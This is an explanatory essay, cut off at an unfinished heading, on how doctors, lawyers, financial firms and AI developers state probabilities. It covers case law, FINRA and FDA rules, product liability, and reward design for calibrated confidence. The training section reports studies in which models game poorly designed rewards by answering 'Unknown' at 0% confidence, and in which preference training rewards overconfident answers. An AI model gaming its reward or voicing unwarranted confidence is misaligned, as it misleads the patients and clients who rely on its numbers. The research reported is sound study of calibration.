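The leading American case on survival statistics began in 1980, when surgeons removing Miklos Arato's kidney found cancer in his pancreas. His doctors recommended chemotherapy and radiation, a combination that had shown some promise in trials. They told him that most people with pancreatic cancer die of it and that he would be incurable if it came back. They didn't tell him that only 5% to 10% of patients survive five years. He had ticked a box on a form saying he wanted the truth about his condition, but according to his doctors, neither he nor his wife asked about his life expectancy in more than 70 visits. He died about a year after the operation. His family sued, arguing that if he had known the figures, he would have refused the treatment and put his business affairs in order.

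The jury sided with the doctors, and the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict. In *Arato v. Avedon*, Justice Arabian (1993) wrote that doctors must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant when deciding on treatment. The court declined to rule that this always includes survival statistics, because patients and circumstances vary too much, and left the question to juries. Doctors must disclose the risks of the treatment itself, but for life expectancy, the court said a jury could consider what skilled doctors normally tell patients. The defense's experts said doctors shouldn't give such figures unless the patient directly asks, while the family's expert said a patient like Arato should have had them.

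The court also held that doctors had no duty to give Arato the figures for the sake of his business, since a doctor is not a financial adviser. Arato's own conduct also weakened the family's claim. Several months into his treatment, he read a newspaper article that put five-year survival at 1% for men with the disease. He showed it to his oncologists, continued the treatment, and apparently made no changes to his financial plans.

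Arabian wrote that statistics from groups of patients are "inherently unreliable" as a guide to one patient's fate. That goes too far, since a group's frequency can still be the best available estimate for someone in it. The doctors had reason to think Arato's chances were better than average, because they had found his tumor early, in a less dangerous part of the pancreas, and had apparently removed all of it. Those were reasons to adjust the figure and explain why, but they don't show that he was better off without one. The court decided only that the doctors didn't automatically break the law by leaving out the statistics, and it did not suggest that they would have been liable for giving them to him.

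In 2015 the UK Supreme Court took a stricter view of doctors who don't disclose a risk. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby. Women with diabetes had a 9% to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention this risk, because serious injury to the baby was much less likely and the doctor thought most women told of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was deprived of oxygen and developed cerebral palsy.

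In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, Lords Kerr and Reed (2015) held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any "material" risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realize that this particular patient would. They rejected the lower courts' test for deciding what patients should know, which was whether a responsible body of doctors would also have stayed silent. Montgomery had repeatedly expressed concern about the baby's size, and she didn't also have to ask for "exact risks".

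This test "cannot be reduced to percentages", because a risk's importance also depends on how bad the harm would be, what the patient hopes to gain and what the alternatives are. For example, Kerr and Reed cite an earlier case in which chickenpox in pregnancy carried a risk of about 1% of causing brain damage, which could be important to a mother even if her doctor thought it insubstantial. So a doctor can't use a cutoff, such as 5%, to decide what to disclose. Percentages can still be useful in the disclosure itself, because the doctor must make the information comprehensible and a patient may need to know the size of a risk to weigh it against the others.

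The choice of event made a large difference in this case. The health board's experts emphasized the small chance of a grave injury to the baby, while the court emphasized the 9% to 10% chance of a frightening emergency that could also injure the mother. The judgment is unclear about one of the smaller figures, a risk of about 1 in 500 that the baby's arm nerves will be damaged. One paragraph gives it as the risk once the baby's shoulders are stuck, but another seems to give it as the risk before labor. If the first reading is right, a diabetic mother's risk before labor is about a tenth of that, or 1 in 5,000. An AI that gave a patient "1 in 500" without saying what had to happen first could easily mislead her.

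Both rulings matter to doctors who use AI, though neither decides what an AI developer must tell a patient. If an AI estimates that a British doctor's patient has a 9% risk of a serious complication, the doctor can't justify withholding that risk from the patient just because her colleagues would.

Doctors' words for probability have also caused problems in court. Merz, Druzdzel and Mazur (1991), in *Verbal Expressions of Probability in Informed Consent Litigation*, reviewed more than 450 American court opinions issued over 40 years. Doctors who testified about a procedure's risks often used verbal probabilities, and the same expression could stand for a broad range of numbers, although terms such as "low" generally went with smaller numbers than "high". The severity of the possible harm also seemed to influence which word a doctor chose. A judge who hears that a risk was "low" may therefore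 not know whether the doctor meant that it was improbable, not very serious, or some mixture of the two. Merz and colleagues proposed a standard vocabulary to reduce the ambiguity. Because they studied testimony given after something had gone wrong, their results don't show whether doctors who give patients numbers are sued less often.

### When a lawyer's wrong prediction is negligent

Lawyers generally aren't liable just because a prediction was wrong, a rule American courts call judgmental immunity. *4-7 Judgmental Immunity* explains that the rule protects a lawyer who acted with reasonable care and skill, whether the mistake was a prediction about the law or a tactical decision. In Florida, according to the law firm Cole, Scott & Kissane, the lawyer must have acted in good faith and made a diligent inquiry. A lawyer who reads the relevant cases and thinks carefully before telling a client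 he has a 70% chance of winning is therefore protected if he loses. A lawyer who guesses without doing that research isn't protected, whether she says "70%" or "good prospects".

The protection can extend even to advice that sounds certain. Hinshaw's *Judgmental Immunity or "Error in Judgment" Rule Bars Legal Malpractice Liability* describes Whirlpool's suit against lawyers who had given the appliance maker an "unequivocal" opinion about import duties on some handles. It later appeared that Whirlpool might owe the duties after all. The lawyers argued that the law had been unsettled and that they had used informed judgment. The trial court let the claim continue, but the rule ultimately barred it. Whirlpool would still have been better off knowing that the law was unsettled.

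Other courts require lawyers to disclose that kind of uncertainty. In a Nebraska case, *Wood v. McGrath*, a client said that her lawyer hadn't told her about an unsettled legal question before she agreed to a settlement. LMICK's *The Risk Manager, Spring 1999* (1999) reports that the court said judgmental immunity can protect a lawyer who gives a wrong opinion on unsettled law, but not one who fails to tell the client that the law is unsettled. The client might have preferred to risk a trial, especially because courts in other states had decided the question in favor of people in her position. The court didn't require a percentage, but "about 60%, because courts disagree on one important question" would give a client more of what she needs than "we should settle".

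English courts also judge advice by what the lawyer could reasonably have thought at the time. Out-Law's *'Steps of court' settlement was not negligent, court rules* describes the case of Mrs. Dunhill, who settled a road accident claim for £12,500 after her main witness failed to come to court. The Supreme Court later called this a "gross undervaluation" and set the settlement aside because she had lacked the mental capacity to agree to it. The High Court nevertheless found that her lawyers hadn't been negligent in advising her to accept.

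In *Moy v Pettman Smith*, a barrister at the door of the court did not advise her client to accept an offer, and he ended up with much less. She hadn't explained that the judge might exclude essential evidence. The Court of Appeal thought she should have given him more detail. The House of Lords disagreed and found her advice within the range expected of "reasonably competent counsel", in the words of the LCCSA (2005) summary. It judged her by the choices her client had at the time, after his solicitors' mistakes had made the case much harder. There is less excuse for leaving out a serious weakness when a client consults an AI at home, months before the trial.

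In 2010, the English Court of Appeal considered a case in which lawyers had given a percentage. A company believed its business partners had broken an agreement by buying a Latvian mobile phone network. Its law firm called the breach "clear", said the partners' offer to settle was inadequate and recommended arbitration, a private alternative to a trial. In a later letter, the firm put the chance of proving the breach at 70% or more. The company went to arbitration, then sued the firm over its advice.

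The Court of Appeal held that the advice was negligent because the lawyers had hardly examined how much compensation the company could recover if it proved the breach, not because the 70% had turned out badly. The 70% was only the chance of proving the breach, so the company could have won on that point and received almost nothing. The judge who wrote the main opinion also thought the firm had been negligent to call the breach "clear" when there was a serious argument on the other side. The first letter contained no percentage, so avoiding numbers hadn't protected the firm.

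Clients rarely win malpractice cases over settlements. Between 2008 and 2017, courts in eleven American states issued 16,741 reported opinions in legal malpractice cases, and only 125 of them involved a lawyer's conduct or advice in a settlement. The client won a verdict in nine of the 125. Reported opinions leave out disputes that ended quietly, so these figures don't measure how often clients receive bad advice. But they suggest that lawyers have little reason to fear being sued over a carefully estimated percentage.

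### Projections for savers

American financial firms have a more specific reason to avoid some numbers. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has long barred them under Rule 2210 from predicting or projecting investment performance in most communications with the public. The rule also bars exaggerated or unwarranted forecasts, so a firm can't avoid it by replacing "this fund will return 8% a year" with "this fund will almost certainly do well".

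FINRA makes an exception in Rule 2214 for investment analysis tools, which are interactive programs that use simulations and statistical analysis to show the likelihood of various investment outcomes. The exception covers calculations like the retirement simulation that gives a saver an 80% chance that his money will last. The firm must describe the tool's method, main assumptions and limitations, and explain that results may change each time someone uses it. It must also state that the projections are hypothetical and don't guarantee future results.

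FINRA allows a firm to give a numerical probability in the setting where a saver is most likely to want one, if the firm explains where the number came from. A brokerage's chatbot could probably run a simulation tool and report its result with the required disclosures. An "80%" that the chatbot wrote without running a simulation would be hard to fit within the exception.

In 2023, FINRA proposed letting firms show projections to institutions and some very wealthy investors, which would have changed little for an ordinary saver. FINRA's rules apply only to its member firms, so they don't directly govern a general-purpose AI assistant that a saver uses on his own.

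### Risk scores in medical software

In the United States, a medical AI developer may have to consider device regulation before lawsuits. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* lists the four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyze medical images or certain signals, such as those from a diagnostic test. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

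In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on the third condition that treated a "risk probability or risk score" for a specific disease as a specific output, which took software that gave one outside the exemption, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) recount in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The same sentence of the guidance also covered software that reported that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease, so replacing "12% risk of heart disease" with that phrase would not have avoided regulation.

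The FDA deleted the sentence on January 6, 2026, but did not accept that risk scores meet the third condition. It gave examples of risk software for which it will use enforcement discretion, meaning it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules even though they may apply. Gonzalez and Newberger describe an example about heart disease and two variations on it.

| Software that gives a clinician a patient's risk | FDA's approach |
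|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Enforcement discretion |
| Does the same but also uses genetic variants with no established relevance | Device oversight |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Review before marketing |

These distinctions depend on the evidence behind the risk and how urgently the clinician must act, which are better reasons for regulation than the use of a number. But the FDA doesn't specify how far in the future a predicted event must be for the prediction to qualify. It can also withdraw enforcement discretion more easily than Congress can change an exemption, so developers who rely on that discretion take some risk.

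Law firms disagree about how much the FDA's new guidance changed. Cooley reads it as accepting that software offering a single recommendation can qualify for the exemption. Covington says the FDA kept its interpretation of the law and merely extended enforcement discretion to such software when only one option is clinically appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger agree with Covington. The distinction may not matter to a developer this year, but it would if the FDA changed its policy.

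More importantly for AI advisors, the exemption covers only software for health professionals, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that tells patients their own risk. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance doesn't address AI and announces no new policy for health chatbots, symptom checkers or other tools for patients. At the time, the FDA was planning to revise a separate policy on medical apps, which might address these tools. Whether a chatbot outside the exemption is a medical device depends largely on what its developer intends it to do. A company that advertised a chatbot as a way for patients to learn their chance of a heart attack would find it hard to argue that the chatbot had no medical purpose.

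The FDA also revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products, such as fitness trackers, and this guidance does encourage vagueness. A tracker may suggest that a user consult a health professional when a reading falls outside a certain range, but it may not call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will learn that they should see a doctor but not why.

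### Claims against AI developers

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but not that the maker was careless. If she makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A court could therefore order a developer to disclose any records it kept of its model's medical forecasts.

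The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. A patient who was physically harmed after an AI greatly understated a drug's risk might have a claim, but a client who lost a settlement because of a wrong percentage would have to rely on other laws.

Even the patient's claim would be uncertain, because the Directive's preamble excludes information from its definition of a product. An Austrian newspaper mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but in 2021 the EU's highest court held, under the previous directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI developer could argue that a wrong probability is also bad information. The patient could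 reply that the newspaper only printed a mistake, whereas the AI's faulty process produced the number. Her argument seems stronger, at least for software that calculates a personal risk, but courts have not yet decided the point.

Recent US state laws concentrate on who appears to be giving the advice. Since January 2026, California has barred AI developers from suggesting that a chatbot's health advice comes from a licensed professional when it does not. Illinois went further for mental health in August 2025 and prohibited AI from providing therapy, although licensed therapists can still use it for some supporting tasks. Neither law depends on whether the AI states probabilities in words or numbers.

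American courts are also deciding whether chatbots count as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. She alleged, among other things, that one of its characters had posed as a licensed psychotherapist. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on that distinction. The distinction resembles the European question about information and is equally hard to apply to a badly calibrated "80%", which is both a statement and the result of how a developer built and tested a model.

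Developers' own rules on regulated advice don't settle these questions either. A disclaimer may make a user's reliance on an answer less reasonable, but a court might give the disclaimer little weight if the product was designed to estimate people's chances in court.

### An AI says 80% and the client loses

Suppose the client described earlier lives in the United States. She has $100,000 at stake, a trial would cost her $10,000, and she has a settlement offer of $45,000. An AI built to assess lawsuits tells her that she has an 80% chance of winning. That makes a trial worth $70,000 on average, so she rejects the offer. She loses at trial and sues the AI's developer for negligence.

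She must first persuade the court that the developer owed her a duty of care. A lawyer clearly owes a client that duty, but it is much less certain that an AI developer owes it to a user, especially when the user's loss is purely financial. The developer will also rely on any limits on liability she accepted in its terms of use. If a human lawyer had passed the 80% figure on to her as advice, she could sue the lawyer instead, and he would have to show that he had checked it with reasonable care.

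Next she must show that the developer was careless. Losing the case is weak evidence of that, because one in five clients with a true 80% chance will lose. Suppose she suspects that people who hear "80%" from this AI actually win only half the time. If a judge thought before the verdict that there was a 10% chance she was right, the loss should raise that to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.22$$

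or about 22%. In an ordinary civil case, she needs to show that her claim is more likely true than not.

Calibration records could provide much better evidence. Suppose the AI had given "80%" in 500 earlier cases with known results. If that number was accurate, the wins would usually fall between 382 and 418. A record of 250 wins would be overwhelming evidence that the AI's "80%" was too high, whereas 400 wins would give the developer a strong defense. She could still argue that the AI was unreliable for cases like hers. If it had given "80%" to 50 people who, like her, were suing without a lawyer, and only 25 of them had won, the developer could not answer her complaint by pointing to a good overall record. The developer could fairly reply that anyone who searches enough small groups will eventually find one with bad results by chance.

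A poor forecasting record would show that the number was wrong but not, by itself, that the developer was careless. The plaintiff would have a strong argument if the developer had known about the record and done nothing. If the developer had never compared the AI's forecasts with outcomes, the plaintiff could argue that a careful company would have done so before telling people what their lawsuits were worth. The developer might respond that the AI had exercised something like a lawyer's informed judgment, but judgmental immunity requires reasonable care, and a company that had run no tests would struggle to show that it had taken any.

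She must also prove that the wrong number caused her loss. The American Bar Association explains that when a client sues a lawyer, courts generally hold a "trial within a trial" to decide what would have happened if the lawyer had done the job properly. Here, the question is whether she would have settled if the AI had given her a careful estimate. If that estimate was 70%, she would probably have refused the $45,000 anyway, since 70% is still above her break-even point of 55%. If it was 50%, she could plausibly say that she would have settled. Her messages to the AI might support that claim, for example if she had written that she would take the money unless her chances were very good. In the 2010 English case, the Court of Appeal held that when a client follows advice to fight on, a court should normally infer that the advice caused that decision, and the lawyer must show otherwise. An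 American court might not treat an AI's estimate the same way.

If she proves all this, her loss is the $45,000 she would have received plus the $10,000 she spent on the trial, or $55,000.

Suppose the AI had told her she had "very good prospects". She would have to prove the same things, as well as what the phrase meant. The developer could say it meant 60%, and the AI's earlier forecasts would be harder to check. Vague words would therefore hide the evidence against a developer whose model was badly calibrated, but they would deprive a developer with a well-calibrated model of its best defense.

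## Training models to state calibrated probabilities

Telling a language model to be honest about its uncertainty isn't enough to give it a good calibration record. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further by scoring its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more probable. If the scores favor confident guesses, the model will learn to guess confidently.

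### Why a confident guess costs nothing

The simplest scoring scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 20% chance of naming the right dose of a drug, it scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by writing "I don't know". A wrong answer scores 0 whether it sounds certain or hesitant, so the scheme doesn't reward the model for expressing doubt.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that models keep stating falsehoods confidently even after further training because the tests used to evaluate them reward guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten widely used AI tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers want high scores on these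 tests, and a model that answers "I don't know" when unsure will score lower than an equally knowledgeable model that guesses.

Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers. The test's instructions state a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns, on average,

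$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is more than zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point. At 75% it costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and at 90% it costs 9. With the 75% threshold, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

This scheme works for "Which drug do doctors try first?" but not for "Will it work for me?" If the treatment has a 70% chance of working, "yes" falls short of the 75% threshold, so the best-scoring answer is "I don't know", even though the patient needs to hear "70%". Kalai and colleagues don't require models to state probabilities, partly because the results can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." To train a model to give outcome probabilities, though, a developer has to score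 the probability it states.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose the true chance that a treatment works is $p$ and the model states $q$. The treatment works with probability $p$, and the Brier penalty is then $(1-q)^2$. Otherwise the penalty is $q^2$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The model can't change $p(1-p)$, which reflects how unpredictable the outcome is, but it can reduce $(q-p)^2$, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. So the model does best by stating the true chance. These are the penalties when the true chance is 70%.

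| Stated chance | Penalty if it works | Penalty if it fails | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the penalty were the unsquared gap between the stated chance and the outcome, the model would learn to exaggerate. For an event with a 70% chance, the average penalty would be 0.42 for saying "70%" but only 0.30 for saying "100%".

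The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, or log score, which penalizes a forecast by $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to what happened. It is also lowest on average for an honest forecast, but it gives more relative weight to underestimates of rare events. Suppose a serious side effect occurs in 1 patient in 100 and a model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. Under the Brier score, this mistake adds only 0.00008 to the average penalty, a hundredth of what a forecast of 79% adds when the true probability is 70%. Under the log score, it adds 0.014, nearly two thirds of what the 79% forecast adds. A developer who cares about rare side effects therefore has a good reason to prefer the log score.

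### Adding calibration to the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same question several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model give an answer and its confidence. The model earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on its confidence in either case. A right answer at 80% confidence earned 0.96, a wrong answer at 80% lost 0.64, and a wrong answer at 10% lost only 0.01.

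It might seem that a model could cheat by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues proved that this doesn't pay. If a model has probability $p$ of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which rises with $p$, so it always does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The same argument works for any reward in which correctness has at least as much weight as the Brier penalty. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, the expected reward becomes $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. On hard questions, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would then earn more than an honest attempt.

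Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do learn to cheat in this way. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with various rewards. The table shows its accuracy on questions about a set of source texts, some of which they had removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point if correct | 63% | 43% | 21% |
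| 1 point if correct, minus the Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| 1 point if correct, minus twice the Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| 1 point if correct, minus the log penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the badly designed rewards, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" and stated 0% confidence, which was accurate but left the question unanswered. The log penalty caused more damage than the doubled Brier penalty because it has no upper limit, so the single point for a correct answer can't always outweigh it.

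*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the log score but avoided this problem by splitting the task in two. The model first answered the question. The researchers then treated that answer as fixed and scored only the model's stated confidence, which it gave on a scale from 0 to 10. The model couldn't improve its score by giving a worse answer, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

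Both projects greatly improved calibration on the kind of question used in training. The next table gives the calibration error, the average gap in percentage points between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. It compares the model trained with the Brier reward to one trained only to be correct, and the model trained with the log reward to the original model.

| Reward and test questions | Without calibration training | With it |
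|---|---|---|
| Brier, same task as training | 37 | 3 |
| Brier, six unfamiliar sets | 46 | 21 |
| Log, same task as training | 35 | 2 |
| Log, medical exam questions | 45 | 11 |
| Log, common-sense questions | 28 | 29 |

The gains partly carried over to unfamiliar questions. But the average error was 21 points, so answers a model gave 80% confidence could easily be right only about 60% of the time, which is too inaccurate for someone deciding whether to settle a lawsuit. The medical result is more encouraging because the model had trained only on trivia, but it got only about half the medical questions right, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well (AUROC 0.66).

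In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, training the original model only for correct answers raised its calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 40 points to 46, with almost no change in accuracy. When they told the trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on the training task fell only from 37 points to 34. A developer who wants calibrated numbers therefore has to change the reward, because better instructions help much less.

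### Getting models to use the whole scale

One reason for the remaining errors is that models start with a narrow range of confidence levels. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model produces, so a model that almost always states 95% confidence rarely receives the higher reward that 40% would bring on a hard question. One model trained with the reward that Damani and colleagues designed had 39.1% lower accuracy on a hard set of math problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

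Wang and colleagues added a preparatory stage that teaches the model to use the whole scale. They had the model answer each question 50 times and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right (60%), each right answer gets a target of 80% and each wrong one gets 30%, so the targets still average 60%. They then trained the model on equal numbers of examples for each target, so that it practiced low numbers as often as high ones. They didn't train it to imitate the reasoning behind wrong answers.

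They tested this with five reinforcement learning methods, training a model on math and then giving it eight sets of other questions. The preparation lowered the calibration error on the unfamiliar sets from between 24 and 48 points, depending on the method, to between 17 and 19. It did so without reducing accuracy, but an error of 17 points is still large.

The researchers also trained some versions of the model to rate their confidence as "low", "medium" or "high", and others to give a percentage. When training included the preparatory stage, the percentages separated right answers from wrong ones better on math (AUROC 0.86 versus 0.80) and slightly better on the unfamiliar sets (0.71 versus 0.68). Three labels can't express as many distinctions as a hundred numbers. So a developer who prefers to show users words may still do better to train the model with numbers and convert them to words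 afterward.

Other work in 2026 changes what the reward covers. *RL-ARC* also uses the confidence that a model states about its reasoning, not just about its answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* trains accuracy and calibration separately, because improving one can interfere with the other. This is consistent with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which shows that the best possible model under their reward would be both accurate and calibrated, since training may have trouble reaching that model. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the method that separates the two had the lowest error on unfamiliar questions, but only after the preparatory stage.

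Developers can also choose which kind of error to discourage more. Tan and colleagues designed a reward that is highest for honest confidence but penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, saying "90%" reduces its reward nearly three times as much as saying "50%". In their experiments, rewards of this type generally made models less overconfident. Such a reward could be useful for an AI that recommends drug doses, since a patient may act on a wrong answer if it sounds certain. It would be risky for outcome probabilities, because a low number isn't always the cautious one. Understating a client's chance of winning may lead her to accept a poor settlement, and understating the chance of a side effect could injure a patient.

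### Training on events that have happened

The experiments above trained models to judge their own answers. A developer can also train a model to estimate the probabilities of real events, using cases whose results are already known. The developer gives the model the information available beforehand, asks for the probability of a defined event, and scores the number against what happened. Turtel and colleagues trained models this way in 2025, using outcomes as a reward, and Damani and colleagues adopted part of their method.

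A single outcome is a noisy training signal, since a treatment with a 90% chance of working fails one time in ten. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO, a popular training method, made models highly overconfident about chance events, while two other methods, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated models when using the same log reward. GRPO compares several attempts at a question and divides the differences in their rewards by how spread out those rewards are, which removes information that the scoring rule depends on.

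Suppose a treatment works 90% of the time, and the model tries saying "85%" and "95%". Both numbers are off by 5 points, so training should favor neither. When the treatment works, "95%" has the better Brier score by 0.02. When it fails, "85%" has the better score by 0.18. These balance, because

$$0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.018$$

GRPO divides the score differences so that both end up the same size. "95%" then scores higher than "85%" nine times out of ten and lower by the same margin the tenth time, so training pushes the model toward 100%. Developers can fix this by leaving out the division, as Damani and colleagues did. A proper scoring rule therefore doesn't guarantee calibration if the training method distorts the scores.

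*Uncalibrated Reasoning* suggests that when many similar outcomes are available, a developer can reduce the noise by training the model to match their frequency. If 700 of 1,000 patients in a trial improved, the target is 70%. This works for common treatments but not for unusual lawsuits. To teach the model how one patient's chance differs from another's, the developer also needs the patients' individual records.

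Training on past events can reward a model for remembering results rather than estimating probabilities. If the model has already read that a company lost a famous lawsuit, it can earn a nearly perfect score by giving the company a 2% chance of winning. It may then learn to give extreme probabilities for new cases whose results it can't know. Developers need events that happened after the model's training text was collected, or private records that were not in that text.

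### What is harder in medicine, law and finance

A developer can collect thousands of trivia questions with answers in a day, but many medical and financial outcomes take years to learn. Developers could train on events that resolve sooner, such as whether a patient returns to the hospital within a month or whether a judge lets a case go to trial. But calibration got much worse in the experiments above when the type of question changed, so a model calibrated on one-month outcomes could still be poorly calibrated on ten-year outcomes.

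Developers never observe some outcomes. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a system that sends each message to one department and learns whether that department was the right one but, if it wasn't, does not learn which one was. Reinforcement learning can use such partial results, but a developer who trained a model only on patients who took a drug would know little about how accurate its forecasts are for patients who refuse the drug.

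Most calibration training also uses questions with one correct answer, and it's uncertain how well this prepares a model to predict outcomes. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* reports that a model trained only on such questions made better-than-random predictions about experiments with CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. But better-than-random predictions can still be poorly calibrated, so a developer who wants calibrated probabilities for treatment outcomes should train and test the model on those outcomes.

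Training on human preferences can also undo a model's calibration. Developers often show people two answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A client shown "You have a strong case" and "About 55%, but I haven't read the other side's documents" may well choose the first, although the second is more useful. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe research by Leng and colleagues, who found that automated judges trained on such preferences gave higher scores to answers that expressed high confidence, regardless of quality. This may help explain why, in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of models' wrong answers carried no hedge.

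Leng and colleagues tried to correct the bias in the automated judges. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested two versions of this correction on trivia questions and found calibration errors of 33 and 36 points, about the same as the original model's 35. Scoring confidence directly against the correct answer worked far better. A developer who trains a model on human preferences after training it for calibration should measure its calibration again afterward.

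### Judging words by what a listener concludes

Some earlier researchers tried to train models to express the right degree of certainty in words, which would suit a developer who wants verbal probabilities by default. In 2022, Mielke and colleagues pursued what they called linguistic calibration by training a separate system to predict whether a model's answer was right. As Ulmer and colleagues explain, that prediction then selected a signal that controlled how certain the model sounded. The certainty expressed could be only as accurate as the separate system's prediction.

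In 2024, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues introduced LACIE, a training method that uses two models. One answers a question, and the other acts as a listener and rates how confident the answer sounds. Training favors answers that sound confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. This approach is sensible because a phrase like "I'm fairly sure" is useful only if the listener draws the right conclusion from it.

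*Rewarding Doubt* reports a calibration error on trivia questions of 12 points for LACIE and 2 points for the numerical method. The LACIE figure comes from the original LACIE paper, so the test conditions may have differed. LACIE's use of a model as the listener is a larger problem for advice, because models don't always interpret probability words as patients do. The models that Jackson and colleagues tested put "common" at 36% on average, while people put it at 59%. A developer would need to test the trained wording on real patients.

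### Adjusting the numbers after training

A developer can also correct the model's numbers without retraining it. If the model's "90%" answers are right 70% of the time, software can replace "90%" with "70%" before the user sees it. This takes little compute, but it can't improve discrimination. For example, if the model says "90%" for every case, users will see "70%" for every case.

A more ambitious version trains a second system to estimate the chance that the model's answer is right, using the answer itself or the model's internal activity. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested a system that used internal activity. On trivia questions, which it had trained on, its error was 2 points, slightly better than their own method. Its error rose to 21 points on medical exam questions, against 11 for their method, and to 48 on common-sense questions, against 28 for the unadjusted model. Damani and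 colleagues found a similar but smaller drop in performance when they used a full second language model, which also requires more computation for every answer. MedJev's adjustment for hospital deaths also didn't work reliably on another task. Adjustment makes most sense for a product that answers one type of question, such as a hospital's risk tool, and least for a general assistant.

### Calling a calculator

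For some questions, the model can calculate the probability with an existing formula instead of estimating it. If a patient asks for his risk of a heart attack or stroke, the model can ask for any details he left out, run the PREVENT equations, and report the result with its source and the ten-year period it covers. A developer can check each of these steps the same day, without waiting to see whether the patient has a heart attack or stroke, so a simple reward for correct answers works well here.

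The training cases need to include some where the calculator shouldn't be used. Otherwise, a model could earn its reward by inventing a missing cholesterol level, or by applying the equations to an 85-year-old, for whom they weren't designed. Models aren't naturally good at noticing such gaps. In *Wrong with Confidence*, when models answered questions that didn't make clear what they referred to, only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption about it. The developer should reward the model for asking for the missing detail and penalize any number based on a detail the model invented.

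A calculator is also easier to update. When the new US cholesterol guideline replaced its risk formulas, a developer whose model used a calculator could have swapped in the new formulas. A model that had learned to imitate the old formulas would have needed retraining, and until then it would have kept overstating patients' risks.

### Withholding a number

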